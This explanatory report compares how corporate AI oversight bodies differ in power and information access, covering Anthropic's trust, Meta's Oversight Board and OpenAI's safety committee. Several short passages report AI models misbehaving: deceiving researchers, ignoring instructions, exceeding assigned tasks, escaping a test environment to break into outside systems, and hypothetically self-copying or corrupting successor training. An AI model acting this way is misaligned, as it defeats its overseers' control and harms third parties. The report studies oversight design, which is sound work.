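# Formal powers and information access of corporate AI oversight bodies

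## What corporate AI oversight bodies are and the powers they can hold

A corporate AI oversight body is a panel, committee, trust or outside team that checks the conduct of a company developing artificial intelligence, under terms the company has written or agreed to. Some only give advice, while others can hold back a product or replace the company's leaders. Their access to information also varies. One panel may meet the company twice a year, while an outside evaluator may work in the company's offices and have access to its internal tools.

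### How an AI company is governed

AI companies are governed mostly like any other large company. Executives, led by a chief executive officer (CEO), run the business and hire the staff. The board of directors, a small group above the executives, chooses the CEO, sets the company's priorities and can dismiss senior executives. Shareholders own the company and elect the directors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in a 2023 description of its own governance that the main mechanisms of accountability all push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors and companies often pay directors in shares.

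Directors, many of whom work part-time, also rely on what management tells them, even though they are supposed to supervise management. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) concludes that directors need an independent ally inside the company. It suggests the internal audit department for that role, with an ethics board as a further check.

Boards usually divide their work among committees, in which a few directors handle one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of this kind. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI's business.

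Some AI companies have added less common structures to standard corporate governance, including nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors can therefore turn down a profitable release on safety grounds without breaching their legal duties. However, as Anthropic has noted, the PBC form does not make directors answerable to the public. Citizens who think the directors have balanced profit and purpose badly cannot vote to remove them.

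Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which holds a special class of stock and uses it to elect a majority of the company's directors. The trust has no financial stake in the company, so its trustees do not profit from the shares.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. For example, it might require the company to tighten security before giving outsiders access to a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, says these policies share commitments to evaluate and mitigate severe risks.

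Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise at this stage. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might run unauthorized copies of itself on the company's machines or corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator and gains from wider access, but the point about timing holds regardless. If an oversight body's powers begin only at public release, they begin too late to prevent either event.

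### From advice to the choice of directors

Suppose a company plans to release a new model on 1 March, but members of an oversight body think the company hasn't tested it enough for misuse. What they can do depends on the powers they hold.

An oversight body that can only make recommendations is an advisory panel. It can tell the company to test more, for example, but the company can ignore it. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one AI ethics board that could do more than advise, the Oversight Board of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The board's rulings on what users may post bind the company.

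A right to be consulted requires the company to ask the oversight body's members for their views before it decides. Without it, members may learn about a release from the news. Something similar happened at Axon, a maker of police equipment, which announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board.

Some oversight bodies also have a right to a response from the company. This usually takes the form of a "comply or explain" rule, under which the company must either follow a recommendation or give its reasons, usually in public, for not doing so. The company can still release a model against the body's advice, but it has to defend that decision to people who can judge its reasons.

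A power to delay is the first that affects the release date. Its strength depends on when the delay ends. A thirty-day delay allows more tests, but the company can then go ahead with the release whatever the results. A power to delay until the company has dealt with the problem is close to a power to block the release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes this open-ended kind of power, under which the Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

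Approval rights and vetoes are easy to confuse because either can keep a model off the market, but they differ in what happens if the body does nothing. Under an approval right, the release cannot go ahead until the body consents, while under a veto it goes ahead unless the body blocks it.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a demanding majority or quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote) can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction is the cautious outcome depends on whether the board holds an approval right or a veto. If a ten-member board needs six votes for any decision and only five members are available, it cannot act. With an approval right, it would unintentionally block a release, but with a veto it would let the release go ahead even if all five members opposed it.

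The choice between an approval right and a veto also affects who has to produce the evidence. A company that needs approval has a reason to answer the members' questions. A body with a veto must first learn that there is something to object to, and a company in a hurry has little reason to help it. An approval right doesn't solve this if members routinely consent after briefings with little detail, since the company then gets both its release and an endorsement. One body can hold different rights over different decisions. Under the 2024 terms, the SSC approves OpenAI's framework of criteria for launching models, but it has to intervene to delay a particular launch.

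The power to choose directors works differently from all of these. Trustees who oppose the March release cannot order anyone to stop it. They can replace directors, who can replace the CEO, but by then the model may have been in use for months. A veto is stronger for a single decision. The appointment power belongs at the far end of the range because it covers every matter that comes before the board, including matters nobody thought of when they wrote the rules. It may also work without being used, since directors know who can remove them. Anthropic was counting on that incentive when it set up the LTBT, and did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

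Even the stronger powers have legal limits. An outside body can get binding authority through a contract with the company, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the body cannot force the company to obey. At worst, the company is legally liable for breach of contract. Shareholders or others may also be able to overrule, change or abolish the body through a procedure called an override. For example, Anthropic's shareholders can change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees.

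Bodies without binding powers still have some informal ones. Members can publish their objections or resign in protest, and employees who share those objections can threaten to leave, which matters a lot to a company that struggles to hire skilled people.

### What a body gets to know

All of this assumes that the body's members know the tests were thin. How they could find out is separate from what they can do about it, and bodies vary as much in their access to information as in their powers.

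Oversight bodies most commonly get their information from management briefings. OpenAI's leadership briefs its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee also receives regular technical reports and meets people from the safety and security teams. In a briefing, management chooses the topics and the emphasis. A right to notice, which requires the company to tell the body before it takes certain steps, is narrower but gives management less control over what the body learns. The stock held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust carries such a right for actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. The notice may not give the trustees enough information to judge whether the action is wise.

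Reviewers can get closer to what the company knows by reading internal documents and interviewing staff. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique of it by one of Anthropic's teams, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. Staff are likely to be franker in a critique written for colleagues than in a presentation for outsiders.

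Interviews with employees also help because outsiders often do not know what to ask for. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots."

Overseers with direct access to a model can run their own tests. Black-box access lets them only send queries and read the replies, while white-box access lets them inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activity. There are also levels of access between the two. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers.

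Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has given this status to six METR staff, who can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. This gap is called an information asymmetry, and one can also exist between executives and their directors.

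OpenAI followed with embedded assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on what each assessment needs, OpenAI offers them model versions from different stages of training, source code, monitoring systems and talks with researchers, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Access to people is more restricted. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though NPR also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to others.

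Companies may have to trade off an oversight body's power against its access to information. A body made up of employees gets information easily, as Schuett and colleagues observe, but it can hardly bind the company, and management can disband it. An outside body can bind the company by contract but may take longer to learn how the company works.

### Seven bodies by power and information

The table lists the bodies roughly in descending order of formal power. It shows the SSC's terms as of 2024, the LTBT's original 2023 terms, and the position at Meta and Axon in 2023. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is an advisory panel on how the company's products affect users' mental health.

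| Body | Main formal power | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | Notice of certain major corporate actions |
| Oversight Board (Meta) | Overrules the company on what users may post | Material on the cases it reviews |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Can delay a model release, along with the full board | Briefings and reports from management; meetings with safety staff |
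| AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board (Axon, former) | Advice | Two official meetings a year, with ad hoc contact between them |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (OpenAI) | Advice | Discussions with the company |
| Embedded METR staff (Anthropic) | None over decisions; can publish findings, with some redactions | Internal tools and information, close to what the company's risk teams have |
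| Embedded assessors (OpenAI) | None over decisions; can publish findings, with some redactions | Agreed models, code and records; mainly pre-approved staff |

Among these seven bodies, the evaluators with the closest view of the models have no decision-making power, and the trustees and directors who have that power depend largely on what the company tells them. Seven bodies are too few to prove a general pattern.

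METR's work in the autumn of 2026 shows that a reviewer can see a company's private information without having power over its decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and other unpublished data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could and did publish this judgement, but it had no authority to make Anthropic act on it. Readers also could not check much of the reasoning. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

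An oversight body needs information to use its powers. Suppose a committee can delay a release but learns about models from management's briefings. If a briefing leaves out a doubt about a model, the committee still has its full legal authority but no reason to use it.

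## Recommendations and the duty to answer them

A recommendation must go through several steps before it changes what a company does. First, someone must refer a question to the advisers, or the advisers must be free to raise it themselves. They then vote, the company responds, and someone checks whether the company has done what it promised. The process can fail at any step, including the first, because the advisers make no recommendation if the company never asks for one and they can't raise the question themselves.

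### Axon's taser drones

By 2022 Axon's AI Ethics Board was four years old and had 13 members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, law enforcement and civil liberties. It could only advise, but Axon had acted on its advice before. In 2019 the company announced that it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras, and it also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected.

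Axon first raised the idea of an armed drone with the board more than a year before the dispute became public. Police would use it to disarm someone remotely when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. According to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), members feared that police would misuse the drones and use force more often, and that communities of color would suffer most. They voted 8–4 to recommend against even a limited pilot. Because they knew Axon might go ahead anyway, they also insisted on controls for a responsible pilot. They had begun work on a public report.

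On 2 June 2022, a few weeks after the vote, Axon announced a different plan. Following mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, it wanted to install taser drones in schools and other public places and use AI-powered surveillance to activate them. The board had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance. Members pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement, so they must have had some notice of it, but they had not expected a plan so different from the one they had reviewed.

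Nine of the 13 members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the announcement "bypassed Axon's commitment to consult with the company's own AI Ethics Board". They had joined knowing they were "advisory only", and had stayed when Axon rejected their advice earlier. This time they objected to the product, which they thought had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and to Axon's haste.

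Axon paused the project and said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, called it unfortunate that members had left before he could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of the nine board members who resigned, replied that Smith's public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board", as reported in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

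A duty to answer recommendations would not have helped much in Axon's case. The 8–4 vote concerned the police pilot, so Axon would have had to explain why it wanted to run that pilot. The board had made no recommendation on the school drones, so Axon would have had nothing to answer about them. The commitment to consult did cover the school drones, but breaking it carried no penalty. Axon did respond to the resignations and the public criticism.

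### How Meta answers its Oversight Board

Meta must respond to its Oversight Board's policy recommendations and obey the Board's rulings on individual posts. In one April 2025 case, Meta promised to comply within seven days and to treat identical posts in the same context alike where it could. In 2024, the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued only 65 decisions.

The Board can reach many more users through the policy recommendations it attaches to its decisions. These do not bind Meta, but Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). For example, Meta began labelling AI-generated and AI-altered content in May 2024 after the Board recommended it. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook alone.

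Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists five possible answers to a recommendation. Meta can agree to implement it in full or in part, say that it already does the work, say that it is assessing feasibility, or decline to act.

A refusal can still be useful if it gives outsiders an argument they can assess and dispute. In 2025 the Board objected to how Meta handles attacks on groups such as immigrants. Meta leaves up some attacks if it is unclear whether they refer to more than half of the group, and the Board wanted the opposite presumption. Meta refused in its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), arguing that the change would restrict legitimate speech and force users to spell out what they meant.

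Meta can meet the 60-day deadline by answering that it is "assessing feasibility," but this is much less informative than an agreement or an explained refusal, and the assessment can last a year or more. Meta may also abandon a recommendation after agreeing to it. The Board once asked for tools to correct notices that had misidentified which rule a user broke. Meta first promised partial implementation, then dropped the idea because such errors were infrequent and it had other priorities.

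Many recommendations stay open. In its appendix on the second half of 2025, Meta reported on 89 recommendations, counting some groups of similar ones as a single entry. It listed 21 as complete, two as closed without further updates, and 66 as in progress or long-term.

### Who decides that a recommendation is complete

Meta had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by 31 December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta and the Board separately track what happened to those recommendations, using different criteria.

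Meta marks a recommendation "complete" once it has implemented what it agreed to in its response, even if that was only part of what the Board asked.

The Board usually states in advance what would count as implementation. One recommendation concerned CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow posts on Meta's platforms. The Board wanted Meta to give former users access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. As proof, it asked for a list of those users and their waiting times, with at least 75% waiting three weeks or less. Meta built a new application portal, declined to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation complete.

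Meta's labels can also understate what it has done. The Board had asked it to stop presuming that the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", broke the rules when people used it about someone Meta had designated as dangerous. At the end of 2025 Meta still listed this as in progress, because it had changed its internal guidance but not yet the public wording. The Board's data team had already measured a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. That was a simple before-and-after comparison, so news events may explain part of the increase.

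The Board's own classification separates published evidence from Meta's word. As of 18 August 2025 it stood as follows.

| Status according to the Board | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports implementation, or says it already does the work, without publishing proof | 47 |
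| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 12 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

The Board summarizes the same data by saying that 74% of its 317 recommendations are implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. (The rows differ slightly, adding up to 315, with the first four making up about 77%.) MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported a similar figure, about 75%, as the share of recommendations that Meta had implemented. According to the Board's evidence, outsiders can verify at least partial implementation of 107 recommendations, about a third of the total.

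Since the previous annual report, the Board had added 15 recommendations to the fully implemented group and 17 to the partly implemented one. The number that Meta had omitted or reframed also rose, from 16 to 26. The duty to respond had the least effect on this last group, because Meta answered without addressing what the Board had asked.

Meta and the Board both have a stake in their counts. Meta wants to look responsive, and the Board, which Meta funds through a trust, wants to look effective. The Board's count is more informative because the Board insists on proof, but it still depends on Meta for much of the data. According to Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact*, most impact assessments use the company's internal data, while the Board independently checks some changes with Meta's research tools.

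Some recommendations remain unfulfilled for years. After Brazil's October 2022 election, the Oversight Board called on Meta to develop and share measures of how well its election work performs. In October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still published counts of activity, such as accounts removed, but no metrics showing whether its enforcement was effective (Oversight Board, 2026).

### Meta's policy changes of January 2025

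On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would relax its rules on hate speech and replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. A note appears once contributors who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Meta did not consult the Board about these changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*.

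Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Board, confirmed this for the hate-speech rules. "This actually came as a surprise to us," he said in NPR's *Meta Oversight Board co-chair responds to company's decision to end fact-checking* (2025). Hetzner (2025) notes in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision* that McConnell and three colleagues had also issued a more positive statement that week, welcoming changes that would build trust and protect speech.

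The 60-day duty did not apply in January, because the Board had made no recommendation on the plans. On 23 April, the Board decided 11 cases and issued 17 recommendations, some about the new policies. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and noted that Meta had published nothing about any prior check on their human rights effects. The Board asked Meta to identify possible harms to groups including immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people, act to reduce those harms, and report back every six months.

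Meta answered on 20 June, two days before the deadline. It said it had assessed the risks before making the changes and would now assess whether the Board's request was feasible. A year later, Meta's public table still listed its answer as "assessing feasibility" for the effects on LGBTQIA+ people and on people in what the Board calls global majority regions.

The duty led to an answer, but more than five months after the decision, and Meta did not have to suspend the new rules while it considered the advice. Delay does little harm to a company that has already acted. If Meta had needed the Board's opinion before changing the rules, a slow process would have delayed the change.

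In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for an opinion on expanding Community Notes to other countries. The request, *Community Notes PAO* (short for "policy advisory opinion"), covers only which factors should lead the company to exclude a country and how to weigh them. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025), two researchers who study online platforms, told the Board that the question was "unanswerable" in practice because Meta had published no meaningful data on the American pilot. They urged the Board not to give an opinion yet.

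The Board published its opinion on 26 March 2026. It warned of serious human rights risks in some countries but, as VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* points out, made no recommendation on whether expansion was a good idea. Meta dated its response 5 June, 71 days later, and committed to implementing the advice in part.

In September Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with testing before a wider launch, as the Board had recommended. But the Board had not yet received the first report it had asked for, on Meta's criteria for moving from testing to a full launch in each country.

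### Comply or explain in British companies

British listed companies have worked under a comply-or-explain system since the 1990s. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a regulator, publishes the UK Corporate Governance Code, which contains broad principles and more detailed provisions. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) states that companies must apply the principles but can depart from a provision if they explain why. According to Flockhart's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, the UK Listing Rules require companies to disclose these departures.

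Under the Code, for instance, a chair should not stay beyond nine years from first joining the board. A company may keep its chair for a tenth year if it tells shareholders why. Shareholders can then accept the reasons or vote against the chair. Chair tenure, the chair's independence on appointment and the membership of the audit committee are among the most common subjects of such explanations, according to GRC Report's *Financial Reporting Council Review Points to More Transparent UK Governance Reporting*.

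The explanations have often been poor, though they seem to be improving. FM magazine's *UK FRC* describes an earlier review in which the regulator found some departures with no explanation and others with boilerplate too vague to show how the company benefited. In November 2025, the FRC (2025) reported on 100 companies and found that those departing from the Code were increasingly giving clear reasons specific to their circumstances. These findings concern the quality of the explanations and don't show whether having to write one changed any company's decision.

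The FRC acknowledges that treating every departure as suspicious leads some companies to declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better. Similarly, if critics treated every rejected recommendation as a scandal, an AI company might accept the advice in public and then do as little as possible to carry it out.

The British system has advantages an AI advisory panel would lack. Its provisions are known in advance, a regulator reviews the explanations, and the shareholders who read them can vote. A panel would make its recommendations one at a time, and the public would have no vote. If nobody outside the company compares its answers with what it later does, a duty to explain may produce little more than well-written refusals.

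### What AI companies owe their advisers

No frontier AI company appears to have promised its safety advisers a public answer to each recommendation by a fixed date. That includes OpenAI, whose council on well-being only advises. Meta comes closest because it develops advanced models, but the Oversight Board's recommendations concern content on Meta's social platforms, not whether a model is safe to train or release.

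The two subjects overlap a little. In May 2026 Meta agreed to implement part of a recommendation to attach watermarks and information about origin to everything its AI tools generate. It declined to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content on its platforms. A developer could use the same procedure to answer recommendations on dangerous capabilities or internal deployment, perhaps with a confidential annex for details that would help an attacker.

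There is a reasonable case for leaving advisers without any such right. Schuett and colleagues treat whether a board's decisions should bind the company as a design choice, and purely advisory boards have some advantages. Executives may be more willing to show unfinished ideas to people who cannot block them or demand a public reply. Axon told its board about the drone more than a year before the public heard of it, and the members who resigned still valued their early view of what the company was considering. The company can also act sooner because it doesn't have to wait for a formal exchange. Responsibility stays clear, since executives who make the final decision cannot blame a panel for it.

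Unlike a veto, a duty to answer leaves the decision with the company, and having to sign a public explanation makes the company's responsibility clearer. The duty need not cause much delay either, at least for products that are years from sale. Friedman argued that Axon had no need to rush its drone announcement, because it could not have had a drone ready for a couple of years anyway.

The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, because a company that has to publish its answers may ask its advisers fewer or safer questions. Letting advisers choose their own topics would help, but only if they know enough about the company's plans to choose well. A duty to consult them before major decisions would partly solve that problem. Under duties to consult and to publish answers, Axon could still have built the drones, but it would have had to show the board its plan for schools before announcing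 it and publish its reasons if it rejected the board's advice.

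## The power to delay or stop a model release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can hold back a model release, a power that advisory bodies lack even when the company must respond to them in public. The committee started in May 2024 as an advisory panel and gained this power within four months. Its chair has since testified about using it, though OpenAI keeps most of the details private.

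### How a release decision reaches the committee

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's frontier safety framework, sets out how the company decides on releases. It covers three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

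Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, such as tests by human experts or outside evaluators.

If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report that describes them, how well they work, and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release, or it can ask for more evidence. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

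OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject what the group recommends, and the SSC oversees those decisions. After a briefing from leadership, the committee can clear the release, delay it or ask for more data. By this stage the evidence has gone through testers, internal advisers and executives, and the executives may already have set a launch date.

The committee therefore depends on staff it doesn't manage. Lopatto and Field (2026) report that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in May 2026, including a preparedness team that dealt with the framework. OpenAI has since broken up that team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

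### From advice to a right of approval

When the board created the SSC on 28 May 2024, it asked the committee only for recommendations. Four directors were members: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the company's CEO (OpenAI, 2024). The other five were senior technical employees, so six of the nine original members, including Altman, worked for the company whose safety decisions they were reviewing.

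The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. In September OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations and made it an independent committee of the board. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. The committee also gained the power to delay releases, which it shared with the full board.

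At this point the power rested on a decision by OpenAI's own board, which the board could have reversed. That changed in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) under the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. Both officials agreed not to object in return for commitments about the SSC.

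The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains these terms:

- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and it oversees safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- The nonprofit and the PBC must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, in line with earlier practice.
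- The SSC can require measures to reduce risk, up to and including halting a release, even if the model is within the applicable risk thresholds.
- On safety and security issues, SSC members and the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the PBC, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

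Delaware set out its conditions in a Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes them, including the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt releases, and calls the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues".

The term about risk thresholds widens the committee's power considerably. OpenAI writes the thresholds itself, and they cover only three kinds of catastrophe. Under certain conditions, the company may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. If the SSC could only enforce the thresholds, it would have no grounds to stop a chatbot that harmed its users' mental health. Kolter says in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the committee's concerns include mental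 health.

The rule about shareholders also matters because a delay can be expensive. It bars the SSC's members from weighing lost revenue against safety, which directors of an ordinary PBC may do.

They may still have a reason to favor quick releases. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign critical of the change, points out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Three of the four SSC members also sit on the PBC's board.

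Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. But they made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI must notify the California attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a California court would settle disputes.

Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, also intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. This outside check matters because the contract is between two organizations that share nearly all their directors and are therefore unlikely to sue each other.

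### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. The answer came out six months later, when Kolter testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against its leaders. Musk accused them of betraying the company's original purpose in order to make money. The judge later dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

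Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter from the 12 May transcript as saying, "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information before its final review had also delayed the model. Kolter reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

We may learn more about how the committee works from the informal delays. To ask for data, members only have to be unsure whether a model is safe, not convinced that it is unsafe. The delays also suggest that OpenAI waits for the SSC's final review before releasing a model, since a late answer to the committee would not otherwise have delayed a release.

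The testimony was sworn, but it came from the committee's own chair, and the public record doesn't show when or why the formal delays happened. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee's judgement, or that the committee asked only for short delays that did the company little harm. Holding back a flagship model for a month against management's wishes would be much stronger evidence of the SSC's control than getting a few extra days to finish a test.

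Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, but the memorandum lets the committee require them. The difference would matter only if executives refused a request, and according to Kolter they have never refused one.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the decision as OpenAI's own, which leaves open whether the SSC had any part in it. Executives may be more willing to cancel a launch if they expect the committee to stop it anyway, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here.

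### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The most important missing document is the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. OpenAI had to send a copy to the California attorney general, but Not For Private Gain reports that, as of September 2026, the company had told the public nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force.

The contract might show whether the SSC holds an approval right or only a veto. The memorandum describes an "effective" approval right that continues existing practice, but in 2024 OpenAI described that practice as an authority, shared with the full board, to delay releases. Only an approval right would require OpenAI to wait for the committee to finish its review. Kolter's testimony fits an approval right better, but executives could be waiting out of habit or courtesy, which they could drop more easily than a contractual duty.

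OpenAI has also not published the resolution of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board defined the SSC's authority. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to release it, along with the relevant parts of the contract and an account of when and how the SSC has delayed models. It also calls on OpenAI to explain how the company interprets "safety and security", the only matters the approval right covers, and whether the right would survive a stock market listing.

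OpenAI's launch documents don't fill these gaps. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the SSC's view would have been especially useful to outsiders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the launch's safety, and none mentions the SSC.

The committee's say over the rules for releases is also unclear. In 2024 OpenAI said the SSC would approve its framework for launching models. In May 2026 the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. Under it, OpenAI will present material updates to the SSC "for oversight". That could include asking for the committee's consent, but the wording doesn't require it.

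### GPT-4 in India

An approval right does not help if someone deploys the model without asking. Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review models before deployment. Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before the board had reviewed it, according to testimony in Musk's lawsuit by Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee.

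Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an account of the testimony. If people skip a review whenever a model seems harmless, they are relying on the judgement that the review was meant to check.

Microsoft had its own access to the model and its own product to put it in. Its staff were supposed to follow a rule requiring review, but evidently nothing in the deployment process stopped them from going ahead without it. A company could make such a review harder to skip by using software that prevents engineers from opening a model to users until the overseers have recorded their consent. It would also need to define what counts as a release, because the organizers of a trial in one country may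 think of it as a test even though the people using the product are ordinary customers.

The SSC might not be able to prevent a repeat of the Indian case. Its approval right covers the actions of OpenAI's PBC, and its oversight extends to affiliates that OpenAI controls, but Microsoft is an independent company. OpenAI could require the committee's consent before giving a partner access to a model, but whether it does is not public.

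Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged another skipped safety review at the trial, saying that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one and had falsely told others that none was needed. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reports that an expert witness said no board could accept such conduct. The witness was responding to facts that Molo had asked him to assume, so the exchange is not evidence that the events took place.

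### Harm before release

The power to delay or stop a release may also take effect too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had made many safety decisions along the way, such as how to isolate the models and when to resume testing after a warning sign, but none of these was a decision to release a model.

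Release gates are still useful against other harms. A model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or damage a user's mental health, until that person has access to it. OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a model after release, but by then people may have misused it.

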